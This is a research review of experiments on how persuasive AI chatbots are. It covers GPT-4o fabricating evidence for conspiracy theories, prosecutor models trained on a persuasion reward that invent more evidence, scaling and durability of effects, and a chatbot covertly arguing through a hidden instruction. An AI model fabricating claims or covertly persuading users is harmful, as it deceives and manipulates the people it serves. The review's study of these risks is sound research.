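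Corrections reversed the effect. In the first experiment, they lowered belief by 19.2 points on average, to 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant was initially 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behavior. That confidence rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence, then fell to 10% after another copy of GPT-4o rebutted the false claims in a second conversation. The conditions were nearly ideal for a correction, because participants first read that the model might have deceived them, and the correcting model had the full transcript. Someone misled in ordinary life would rarely get a point-by-point rebuttal minutes later.

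### By-product or advantage?

The inaccuracy may be a by-product of making many claims. A model that has to supply 25 facts in a few minutes may run out of well-established ones and add plausible figures that turn out to be wrong. False claims would then accompany persuasion without being more persuasive than true ones. The British fabrication condition and the comparison of conditions with equal numbers of claims both fit this explanation.

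The other reading is that permission to mislead itself makes a model more persuasive. The conspiracy experiments support this. GPT-4o was much less effective at promoting false theories with the accuracy instruction than without it, but made almost as many checkable claims (12.0 per conversation, compared with 12.6), so the number of claims can't explain the difference. Even so, models with a larger share of false claims were not reliably more persuasive. Claude raised belief more than any other model in the table, though its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's.

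Both readings could be right in different cases. If there is plenty of true evidence for a position, replacing a true claim with a false one adds little persuasive power. If the position is false, good evidence is scarce, and a model that can't invent any has less to cite. The accuracy instruction may also have made GPT-4o more hesitant or more willing to concede points, which would weaken its arguments even if false claims were no more persuasive than true ones.

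An experiment to separate the two readings would have to vary the number of claims and their accuracy independently. For example, researchers could randomly assign people to conversations with 10 or 25 claims, and either check every claim before the model sends it or let a third of them be false. They would need to keep length and tone the same, and have the model argue for both true and false positions. With the number of claims held equal, the checked conversations should persuade as well as the unchecked ones if inaccuracy is only a by-product, and less well if permission to mislead is useful, especially for false positions.

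### A reward with no term for truth

Under either reading, a reward based on opinion change does not penalize inaccuracy. A false claim that changes opinions as much as a true one earns the same score, and if it is also easier to produce, training will tend to favor it.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) observed this in simulated trials based on records from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. They trained small Qwen models to act as prosecutors, and another language model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify any evidence not on the list as fabricated.

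With a juror whose belief started at 10%, training raised the average shift from 49 to 86 percentage points for the smaller model and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. The number of fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The models also fabricated more when tested on selling a house and giving nutrition advice, which they had not been trained on. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not favor them over dishonest ones.

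The juror was a language model, and human jurors might be harder to fool. But the increase was far larger than the 2.22-point drop in accuracy in the British experiments, where the reward model chose among drafts and did not change the model that wrote them.

Wei and colleagues then tried to make the models more honest by penalizing them for each kind of dishonest or coercive strategy they used. The penalty cut the number of such strategies by more than half, but training then increased the shift in belief by only about 27%, compared with at least 75% without the penalty, though the instructions also differed slightly. Most of the improvement was in coercive language, and false or distorted evidence was harder to remove. After being trained to recognize their own fabrications, the models did so almost perfectly but used dishonest strategies about as often as before.

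Accuracy therefore has to come from an additional instruction, a penalty during training or a check on each reply before the model sends it. Someone using an open-source model to mislead people can leave all of these out. A check on individual claims would also miss arguments that mislead with true statements. GPT-4o still raised belief in conspiracy theories this way after the researchers told it to be accurate.

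## Is there a ceiling on how far a text can move people?

Most persuasive effects measured so far are below 15 percentage points, far smaller than the effect of a text that convinced everyone. Three things could stop optimization from closing that gap: the end of the response scale, the limit on how persuasive a text in a given format can be, and people's resistance to changing their minds.

The response scale limits the effect a text can have because nobody can answer above 100. Someone who starts at 90 can move at most 10 points toward the text's position. If half an audience starts at 90 and the other half at 40, a text that brought everyone to 100 would have an average effect of 35 pp. Researchers usually choose issues on which average opinion is near the middle, so the scale probably doesn't explain why average effects are around 10 pp. It does help explain why conversations in the British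 experiments moved people who initially disagreed by 15.2 pp, compared with 9.4 pp for all participants.

The other two limits are harder to tell apart. If effects stop growing, writers may have found the best possible 200-word message, or readers may refuse to move further. Changing the format can help separate these explanations. If a conversation moves similar people further than a static message, the readers of the message had not reached their limit.

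### The limit for static messages

In 2024, static messages from language models seemed close to their persuasive limit. For *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had 24 models write 720 messages of about 200 words on 10 American policy issues. The smallest had 70 million parameters, and the largest were GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two of the best models at the time. The researchers randomly assigned 25,982 Americans to read a model's message, a human's message or nothing, and measured their opinions on a 0–100 scale.

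A message from an average-sized model, with 38 billion parameters, moved opinion by 5.8 percentage points. Each doubling in model size added only about 0.9 points, so going from 7 to 14 billion parameters added about as much as going from 300 to 600 billion. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. No model significantly beat the human messages, which earlier research had found persuasive.

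Larger models may have been more persuasive because they completed the task more reliably. The researchers gave each message one point for being legible, one for staying on topic and one for arguing for the correct side. Models that averaged 2 points or less persuaded almost nobody, while the best models already scored the full 3. After the researchers accounted for these scores, model size no longer significantly predicted persuasion. If small models did worse mainly because they sometimes wrote nonsense, making a fluent model larger should add little persuasive power. This evidence is correlational, since size and task completion could both be correlated with some other difference between the models.

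Hackenburg and colleagues put the ceiling for these messages at about 12 pp, but noted that training a model to persuade might raise it. Their results also suggest that the best messages were much more persuasive than average. The standard deviation of true effects (τ) was 3.4 pp between individual messages, compared with 1.0 pp between models after accounting for model size. A message two standard deviations above the average would have an effect of about 12.6 pp, more than double the average. Some of this variation comes from the incoherent messages of small models, so the room for improvement at the top is probably smaller.

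### Does conversation persuade more than a static message?

Conversation raised the limit on how far a model could move people in the British experiments of 2024 and 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned some people to read a 200-word message and others to talk with the model that had written it. Conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.94 percentage points for GPT-4o (a 41% increase) and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5 (a 52% increase).

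Lisa Argyle and colleagues found almost no advantage for conversation over a single message in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In two experiments in May 2024 with 3,681 Americans, GPT-4 tried to move people away from their opinions on immigration or on the teaching of controversial topics in schools. Some people read a single message. Others had a six-turn conversation in which GPT-4 either argued directly or used motivational interviewing, which means asking questions that lead people to find their own reasons to change. The average effects were between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. Direct argument in conversation did about as well as a single message, and motivational interviewing was often the weakest approach.

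Argyle and colleagues wanted to know whether engaging with an argument makes it more persuasive, so they needed to keep the argument the same. They compared one-sentence summaries of what GPT-4 had argued and found that the content largely matched across conditions. In the British experiments, by contrast, the model could introduce new facts at every turn, so people who had a conversation also got more information. Those conversations lasted nine minutes on average, while Argyle's participants spent a few minutes at most.

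Argyle's experiments could also have missed an advantage of the size found in Britain. A 41% increase on an effect of 2.5 to 4 pp is 1.0 to 1.6 pp, and the experiments could reliably detect only differences above about 1.5 pp. They also dealt with immigration and schooling, divisive subjects on which many Americans have firm opinions, whereas the British experiments covered hundreds of issues, including many that people had probably thought little about.

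Other studies that found no difference between static messages and conversations have similar limits. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) compared eight results for static messages with only four for conversations. *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?* (2025) also found the two formats about equally effective. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on 915 Americans who had never been screened. A single message raised intention to take a stool test by 12.9 points out of 100, and a chatbot raised it by 13.8. The 90% interval for the difference runs from about −3 to 5 points, so the chatbot could still have a useful advantage. The chatbot also used motivational interviewing, the approach that did badly in Argyle's study.

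A good static message can come close to a conversation in persuasive effect, perhaps because it can also respond to a person's own reasons, which is one of the main advantages of a conversation. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports an experiment in which Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. A conversation with GPT-5.2 then lowered their belief by 13.1 points more than a conversation about something unrelated. A single message from GPT-5.2 that responded to their reasons had an estimated 79% of that effect (95% interval 58% to 101%).

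In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument. The conversations continued as before, but belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with 10.9 in ordinary conversations, so back-and-forth alone seems to do little. Conversation helps mainly when it lets the model supply more evidence or learn which evidence the person needs.

### Model size and general training

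Larger models were also more persuasive in conversation, again with diminishing returns. Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. Across 17 models, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 pp (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13 pp). They also tried a flexible curve that could level off for the largest models, but it predicted the results no better than a steady gain per tenfold increase. They therefore found no ceiling within this range, but each additional 1.59 pp requires ten times as much compute as the one before.

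The relationship was clearest among open-source models with identical conversational training, which became 1.83 pp more persuasive per tenfold increase in compute. Among commercial models, the estimated gain was only 0.32 pp, and the true gain could easily be zero. Grok-3 used an estimated 12 times as much compute as GPT-4o but was 2.7 pp less persuasive than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o.

At a gain of 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute, matching that version's 3.50 pp lead over the August 2024 version would take about 160 times as much compute. The two versions were apparently the same size, so the developer's later training evidently matters a great deal.

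### The best case in the British experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an AI combining the most persuasive features they tested would move opinion by 15.9 percentage points, or by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict how far each conversation would move opinion, based on its model, training, instructions and personalization. The estimates are the average effects measured in the 500 conversations with the highest predictions.

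The prediction for each conversation came from a forest fitted to other conversations, so a conversation could not reach the top 500 just because its participant happened to change their opinion a lot. This removes most of the winner's curse.

The 15.9 pp is therefore a measured average over 500 conversations, but those conversations may not have shared the same model and instructions, so treating it as the effect of a single, maximally persuasive system is an extrapolation. The researchers did not then test one winning combination on new people. The sample is also small. If opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment, the average of 500 has a standard error of about 0.7 pp, before counting the error in the control group. The figure is also not an upper limit, because the random forest could select only from systems that existed by May 2025.

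### Newer models and campaign ads

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested seven newer models in August and November 2025, with 19,145 participants. It reports the share of people who supported a policy, so a person who moves from neutral to slight agreement counts fully as a new supporter. Its figures are therefore not comparable with effects on a 0–100 opinion scale.

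In August, conversations with the models won over about 20 in 100 people to in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, while a video of a human advocate won over about 14. In conversations against a higher minimum wage, the models won over about 14 in 100, compared with 6 for a campaign ad. The second comparison is weaker because the ad failed to play, so the researchers adjusted a result from an earlier experiment instead. The videos lasted only 30 to 60 seconds, while a typical conversation had seven turns and over 600 words from the chatbot. The comparison is useful to a campaign choosing between an ad and a chatbot, but it does not show that the models argue better than people do.

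The next table shows results for the models tested in November, which argued against each person's existing opinion. Each figure is how many more people per 100 took the model's side than in a placebo group.

| Model | All conversations | Plain instruction to persuade | Instruction to give facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
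| Grok 4 | 11.8 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

The instruction to give facts, which had worked best in the British experiments, nearly halved the effect with GPT-5. A persuasion method tuned on one generation of models may therefore make the next one less persuasive.

The benchmark's researchers conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. Their main evidence is that an older model, Claude 3.5, did no better than campaign ads in a similar experiment. But they did not test an older model alongside the new ones, so differences between the experiments could explain part of the change. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) supports their conclusion, reporting a strong correlation between models' general capability and their success in persuading people. But Grok 4, which scored about twice as high as an earlier OpenAI model on an expert-level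 exam, was the least persuasive model in the November test.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans in the same text chat. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first two experiments, the AI systems moved opinion by an average of 13.9 percentage points compared with the control group.

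World championship debaters were 6.0 pp less persuasive than AI, although they chose their issues, researched them in advance, practiced on real participants and could win £1,000 bonuses. The researchers then gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practice against the AI, review their past performance and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The coached debaters were still 4.1 pp less persuasive than the AI. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising company, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations, moved opinion by 6.9 pp, which was 5.9 pp less than the AI. The AI's lead held in 45 of 49 subgroups of participants.

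The human debaters seem to have been close to a limit set by how much a person can type. Their messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds to arrive, while the AI sent much longer ones almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only matched the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore came from fitting more into the conversation, not from making better arguments word for word. People can speak much faster than they type, so a face-to-face debate might turn out differently.

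The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. After a conversation, 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence. AI was about three times as effective as the canvassers at raising money, but only about twice as effective at changing opinions. The stakes were low, and people may be harder to persuade to make monthly payments from their own bank accounts.

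The AI in that experiment had instructions to explain concretely what a donation would achieve, because the usual approach, giving facts about an issue, may not lead people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that effects on attitudes and behavior were uncorrelated. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but the least effective way to get people to take actions such as signing a petition. A limit on opinion change therefore might not limit action, and a system optimized for one could be poor at the other.

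### How much do people resist?

People with strong beliefs still moved in the GPT-5.2 experiment by Costello and colleagues, which suggests that resistance is not a hard limit. Participants' initial belief in their conspiracy theory averaged 81 out of 100, and the effect did not detectably depend on how confident they were. People who considered the theory very important to their worldview moved by 9.8 points compared with the control group, and others by 14.7, a difference that could be due to chance.

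Although belief fell by 13 points on average, only 23% of those who began above the midpoint of the scale ended below it. The rest still thought their theory was more likely true than false, or had become unsure.

People might also resist more when they know that someone is trying to change their mind. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a GPT-5.6 model arguing for a policy was less persuasive when its intent to persuade was disclosed. In an earlier experiment with GPT-4, Costello and colleagues found no clear drop in persuasion. Belief still fell by 9.1 points among believers who knew the AI's goal, compared with 10.9 among those who did not, but the experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 points or more.

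### Slowing returns without a ceiling

No experiment has yet found a point at which better systems stop moving people who still have room to move, but the results show diminishing returns. In 2026, AI systems with no special training for persuasion reached 13.9 pp, not far below the 15.9 pp for the best combinations in the earlier experiments. The comparison is rough because the 2026 experiments used only 10 issues and longer conversations. A better test would randomly assign people to older and newer models with the same instructions, issues and time limit. If the newest models did no better even among people who initially disagreed, that would be the first good evidence of a ceiling for conversation.

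For anyone with access to the best commercial models, general improvements now seem to matter more than persuasion-specific training. The reward model increased the persuasiveness of commercial models much less than a single update increased GPT-4o's. The reward-model tests ended in May 2025, so its value for current models is unknown. Larger and more capable models sometimes persuaded less, so general capability doesn't fully explain what makes a model persuasive. The choice of model therefore matters, and a campaign can make it using an ordinary randomized test.

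Persuasion-specific training is more useful to someone who has to use an open-source model. The reward model added 2.32 pp to the Llama models' persuasive effect, about what they would gain from nearly 20 times as much training compute. Few groups could afford that much compute, but many could generate a dozen drafts of each reply and send the best one.

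## How long do the changes last?

Most of the opinion change in these experiments fades within weeks or months. Optimization can make messages more persuasive at first, but nobody has published a direct test of whether it also makes the change last longer. The little indirect evidence available is consistent with larger and smaller effects shrinking by about the same proportion.

### Ads, op-eds and conversations

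The best-known evidence of rapid decay comes from the 2006 race for governor of Texas. In *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?*, Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues (2011) randomly chose when Governor Rick Perry's ads would start in each media market and how many would run. The experiment used about $2 million of television and radio advertising and tracked opinion with a telephone poll. According to J-PAL, a research center that specializes in randomized trials, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in the weeks when the ads aired, at a cost of less than $5 per voter persuaded. The ads' effect on opinion the following week was −0.17 points, which is practically zero.

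In *How Quickly We Forget* (2013), Hill, Lo and colleagues measured decay day by day without an experiment. They matched about 12,000 interviews from the 2000 presidential campaign to the ads running in each person's area, and estimated that half of an ad's effect disappeared in about four days. In the 2006 races for governor, Senate and House, half disappeared within one or two days. Campaigns don't choose at random where and when to advertise, so these estimates depend on statistical controls, but they agree with the Texas result.

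Short-lived changes can still affect votes if they happen just before an election. In county election results from 2000, Hill and colleagues found that an ad shown the day before the election had about 28 times the effect of one shown in the previous six weeks. Because effects fade, early success is misleading. Kalla and Broockman warn that campaigns may persuade people early in a race, but voters have often forgotten by Election Day.

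Other kinds of persuasion last longer. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) reports that five newspaper opinion pieces moved readers by about half a point on a 7-point scale, or about 8 pp on a 0–100 scale, and that the effects lasted at least a month. In a 2016 field experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, ten-minute doorstep conversations reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. In a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, GPT-4 argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed, and the drop in belief had not noticeably shrunk after two months.

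Hill and colleagues' explanation is that people form opinions in two ways. Some people update a running evaluation as they listen, and they remember it even after they forget the arguments. Others form an opinion only when surveyed, using whatever comes to mind, which may be an ad they saw that afternoon. The first process produces more durable change but takes more attention, and few people give political ads much attention. Hill and colleagues cite an internet experiment on urban growth in which the effect of strong arguments had mostly worn off after 21 days, except among the few participants who most enjoyed thinking hard. People may think more about an op-ed or a conversation about their own beliefs than about an ad, but the topics also differ, so attention may not be the whole explanation.

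### Follow-ups of conversations with AI

In the first British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations with GPT-4o about ten issues kept 36% of their effect after a month, and conversations about hundreds of issues kept 42%.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tracked a change in opinion in more detail, over nine weeks. Before their main experiment, they randomly assigned 4,423 chatbot users to one of two versions of the chatbot and paid them to discuss social media with it. One version argued that social media is good for mental health, while the other presented both sides. The one-sided version moved opinion by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD after three weeks, between 0.06 and 0.08 SD after five to eight weeks, and 0.03 SD after nine weeks, when it was no longer distinguishable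 from zero. The researchers also planned a follow-up survey for a much more persuasive conversation in their main experiment, but they canceled it.

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments that compared AI with debaters and canvassers. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 participants about the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 pp (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3 pp), or about 14% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 pp, which could easily be zero. Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about 4.5 months, and the earlier conversations had no detectable effect on how much of it they gave away.

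Two smaller studies report changes that lasted two weeks. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), conversations with a chatbot made people readier to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was almost the same size 14 days later. But the study had only 400 participants, and its 95% interval runs from the effect growing by about half to it shrinking by about half. The British results would imply a loss of roughly a third over two weeks, which is well within that range. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) had just 53 participants, of whom 47 returned after 14 to 16 days. The researchers acknowledge that this follow-up period is too short to show the full course of the change.

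A study can test whether an effect lasts by estimating how much the difference between the groups has changed since the conversation, as *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees* (2026) does for a two-week follow-up. This is better than only checking whether the effect is still statistically significant at the follow-up, because a large effect can lose most of its size and remain significant.

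### What a half-life assumes

The half-life of an effect is the time it takes for half of it to disappear. If an effect loses the same fraction of what remains each day, which is called exponential decay, one follow-up is enough to calculate it:

half-life = t × ln 2 / ln(1/r)

Here t is the time until the follow-up and r is retention, the share of the immediate effect that remains. For the conversations with 36% retention after 30 days, the half-life is 30 × 0.693/1.022, or about 20 days. The next table shows the same calculation for the other follow-ups.

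| Conversations | Time until follow-up | Retention | Half-life if decay is exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on ten issues | 1 month | 36% | 20 days |
| GPT-4o on hundreds of issues | 1 month | 42% | 24 days |
| Chatbot on social media | 3 weeks | 58% | 27 days |
| Chatbot on social media | 9 weeks | 16% | 24 days |
| AI compared with expert humans | 10 months (median) | 14% | 3.5 months |

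The first four half-lives are between about three and four weeks, but the last is far longer. With a half-life of 24 days, an effect of 12.9 pp would shrink to less than 0.2 pp after five months and to almost nothing after ten. The measured effect was 1.9 pp. Either the effects of these conversations decayed much more slowly than those of the conversations with GPT-4o, or the decay is not exponential.

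A likely alternative is a fast drop followed by a much slower decline, which Hill and colleagues found for presidential ads. A single follow-up can't distinguish this from exponential decay, because very different curves can pass through the same point. Suppose a conversation moves opinion by 10 pp, and 4 pp remains after 30 days. Under exponential decay, 8.1 pp would remain after a week and 0.04 pp after six months. But 6 pp could instead disappear in the first week and the other 4 pp last for years. The effect would then be half as large as under exponential decay after a week, but a hundred times as large after six months.

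Even several follow-ups may not show whether an effect fades to zero or levels off. For the social media conversations, exponential decay with a half-life of 27 days fits all six later surveys to within one standard error. A drop to a constant 0.07 SD fits almost as well, because each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04 SD. On one of the five survey questions, the effect looks more like a drop followed by a plateau. The chatbot's effect on the belief that scientists agree social media is harmful fell from 0.19 to 0.08 SD in three weeks, then stayed between 0.09 and 0.11 SD through the eighth week. With five questions, one could show this pattern by chance.

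The choice of curve also matters with much more data. Hill and colleagues fitted several standard curves to the same presidential ads. An exponential curve gave a half-life of 11 days, while a power curve, which falls faster at first and then flattens, gave 2 days. They favored the curves with a fast early drop, partly because direct comparisons of recent and older ads showed the same pattern.

### People who don't come back

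A follow-up covers only the people who answer it. As in the original experiments, the effect will look too large if people who oppose a message are more likely to drop out. The estimate can be wrong even if the treatment and control groups return at equal rates. Suppose half of the participants return and have kept 40% of the effect, while the other half have kept only 20%. True retention is 30%, but the follow-up shows 40%.

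Immediate and later effects should at least be measured in the same people, as they were in both of Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-ups. In the longer one, about 69% of participants returned, and return rates did not differ between those who had talked with AI and with humans. AI's advantage also held after statistical adjustments for selective dropout. In the social media test, between 52% and 66% of participants answered each survey, and rates for the two chatbot versions never differed by more than 1.5 percentage points. These checks make it less likely that dropout created the later effects, but people who had lost interest in the topic may still be missing from both groups.

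Some of the decay may reflect politeness wearing off rather than a loss of real opinion change. Minutes after a persuasive conversation, participants may give the answer they think the researchers want, then return to their usual answer later. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness can't easily explain an effect that is still there months later. Politeness could still explain part of the early drop.

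### Does optimization make change more durable?

No published study has tested how long the effects last for a model trained on measured opinion change. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted people only from the first study. They tested fine-tuning and the reward model later, and reported no follow-up for either. The extra 2.32 percentage points that the reward model added to the Llama models' effect could therefore fade faster or slower than the rest.

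The comparison with expert humans comes closest to a test. The AI systems had a simple form of optimization, because their instructions were to give facts, the strategy that had persuaded people most in the earlier randomized experiments. They kept about 14% of their effect, compared with 5% for the human persuaders, but the human figure is very uncertain. If both had kept 14%, AI's lead would have shrunk from 5.6 to 0.8 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues measured a lead of 1.5 pp, with a 95% interval from 0.5 to 2.4 pp. That interval includes 0.8, so the data are consistent with equal retention. The AI systems also differed from the humans in much more than strategy, so a cleaner test would be to follow up people who had talked with the same model under different instructions.

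Facts may make the change last longer by giving people something to think about. But a rapid stream of claims may leave little time to evaluate any of them, and psychologists expect opinion change to be less durable when people have thought less. Hackenburg and colleagues considered this possibility and found no sign that AI's effects faded faster than those of humans, who wrote shorter messages more slowly.

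Evidence from advertising suggests that a stronger immediate effect can fade faster. Hill and colleagues estimated the effect of one candidate running two ads for every one from an opponent. On the same day, this advantage added about 2.5 points of vote share in the lower races and 0.5 points in the presidential race. But the larger effect faded so much faster that six weeks of the same advantage had a similar effect on Election Day, 2.6 points in the lower races and 2.9 in the presidential race. This shows that immediate strength is a poor guide to total influence, but not that optimization shortens an effect, because the comparison was between types of election rather than between optimized and ordinary ads.

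*The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* raises the opposite possibility, that large effects last and small ones don't. Testing this separately from argument quality requires large effects from both strong and weak arguments. Small samples can also make it look as if only large effects last. If effects of 10 pp and 1 pp both keep 40% of their size, the follow-up has to detect effects of 4 pp and 0.4 pp. A survey of ordinary size would probably detect only the first, so only the larger effect would seem to last.

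A direct test of whether optimization changes how long the effects last would be feasible. The reward model raised the Llama models' average effect from about 7.3 to 9.6 pp. If both versions kept 40% of their effect after a month, the difference between them would be 0.9 pp. If the optimized version kept 50% and the other kept 40%, the difference would be 1.9 pp. An 80% chance of telling these two outcomes apart would require about 8,000 returning participants, not counting a control group. The second British study had 27,605 participants.

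### Do the best ads stay the best?

In the retests mentioned earlier, the better policy ads still tended to do better six months later. This is evidence that the ads stayed persuasive, but not that their original viewers still held their changed opinions.

A stable ranking of ads is useful to a campaign even when the effects are brief, because the campaign gets the selection gain again each time it broadcasts the winning ad. But it may have to keep broadcasting. Hill and colleagues conclude that advertising in lower-level races wins votes only temporarily.

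### Optimizing for a later answer

An experimenter who wanted lasting change could score messages by people's opinions a month later instead of minutes later. Neither of the experiments that trained models on measured opinion change did this. The main obstacle is that differences between messages shrink over time, while people's opinions still vary as much as before. If all messages keep 40% of their effect, a difference of 1 pp between two messages becomes 0.4 pp, and detecting it takes about six times as many people (1/0.4²).

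The comparison that took 7,000 people would then take about 44,000. If 69% of participants return, the researcher has to recruit 64,000. The noise may also grow, because people's starting opinions probably predict their answers less well after a month than after a few minutes. To give a reward model as much information as the 56,283 British conversations did, a researcher would need about 350,000 conversations with completed follow-ups.

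The extra cost is worthwhile only if some messages keep more of their effect than others. Suppose a researcher tests 20 messages on 1,000 people each. The immediate effects average 5 pp with a τ of 1 pp, and opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjustment. If every message keeps exactly 40% of its effect after a month, the message with the best immediate score will then be about 0.68 pp more persuasive than average. If the researcher instead chooses using the follow-up answers of the 690 people per message who return, the gain will be only 0.43 pp, because those scores are noisier.

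The result reverses if retention varies between messages. If it averages 40% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, then a month later, choosing messages by their immediate scores gains 0.68 pp, while choosing them by the answers people give at that point gains 0.91 pp. How much retention varies between AI-written messages is unknown, and measuring it would require following up thousands of people for each message.

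## How much of the effect survives outside a paid survey?

In the most direct comparison so far, a chatbot that argued for a position during eight weeks of everyday use moved opinion about a tenth as far as a single conversation in a survey. That experiment did not use optimized text, and nobody has yet compared optimized and ordinary persuasion outside a survey. Some causes of the loss shrink every message's effect by the same proportion, which would leave an optimized message with the same relative advantage, but others could eliminate that advantage.

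### Receiving and accepting a message

The political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person has to receive a message, which means coming across it and giving it some attention, and then has to accept it. Survey experiments mostly measure acceptance, because researchers pay people to receive the message.

Getting people to receive a persuasive message can be harder than persuading them once they do. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) ran ads on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. The ads reached 8,253 people and produced 102 conversations, of which only 73 got past the user's first message. If a conversation moves people by 10 percentage points but only 1% of the audience has one, the average effect on the audience is 0.1 points. For this reason, Simon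 (2026) calls persuasiveness the "easy" part in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*.

Ads that viewers can't skip avoid some of this problem, but people still watch them less attentively than a video in a paid survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's survey effect would remain if it ran as a non-skippable YouTube ad. The median guess was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%.

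### Eight weeks with a persuasive assistant

Velez and colleagues tested both steps in a field experiment, which takes place in people's everyday lives. They built a chatbot with the usual features of a commercial one, such as web search and voice, and emailed nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to invite them to use it. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the chatbot through paid tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks in August and September 2026.

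In the stealth group, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's existing position on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. If a conversation already touched on a related topic such as jobs, money or taxes, the chatbot could add one or two sentences about basic income, at most once per conversation. The control group and the third group used the chatbot without this instruction, but the third group also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey.

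Velez and colleagues chose basic income because it is easy to bring up and few Americans have firm views on it. Even so, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the topic after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggestions for economic conversations to the home page for all three groups. These changes helped raise exposure to 60% by the end. The chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations.

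The next table shows how far each kind of persuasion moved opinion toward the chatbot's side, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Effect on opinion (SD) | Effect on support for $1,500 a month (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One overt conversation | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The researchers call the stealth effect on opinion statistically significant under their preregistered one-sided test, which only checks whether opinion moved in the intended direction. The usual two-sided interval barely includes zero. Weekly surveys during the eight weeks found no effect and no sign of one building up.

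The figures of 1 and 21 pp come from treating support as a yes-or-no vote. On the five-point opinion scale, stealth persuasion moved opinion by an average of 0.05 points and the overt conversation by 0.49 points. These shifts equal about 1 and 12 pp on a 0–100 scale, so the overt conversation was roughly as persuasive as those in the British experiments.

### Why the stealth effect was so small

The 0.034 SD is an intent-to-treat effect, meaning an average over everyone assigned to the stealth chatbot, including the 40% who never saw it mention basic income. Leaving those people out would bring back self-selection, because people who often discuss money with a chatbot may differ from those who don't.

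The effect on people who received the message can still be estimated by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the increase in exposure that assignment caused. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who got at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points, so the intent-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD becomes about 0.07 SD. This assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never got an argument.

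Even people who received the stealth message therefore moved only about a fifth as far as those in the overt conversation. Failure to receive the message halved the average effect, and something else must explain the remaining factor of five.

Fading may explain part of the gap, since some people had last heard about basic income weeks before the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation within 24 hours of that survey that gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. Among them, the estimated effect of receiving the message was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure but only two-fifths of the overt effect. The researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main results, and the estimate is imprecise.

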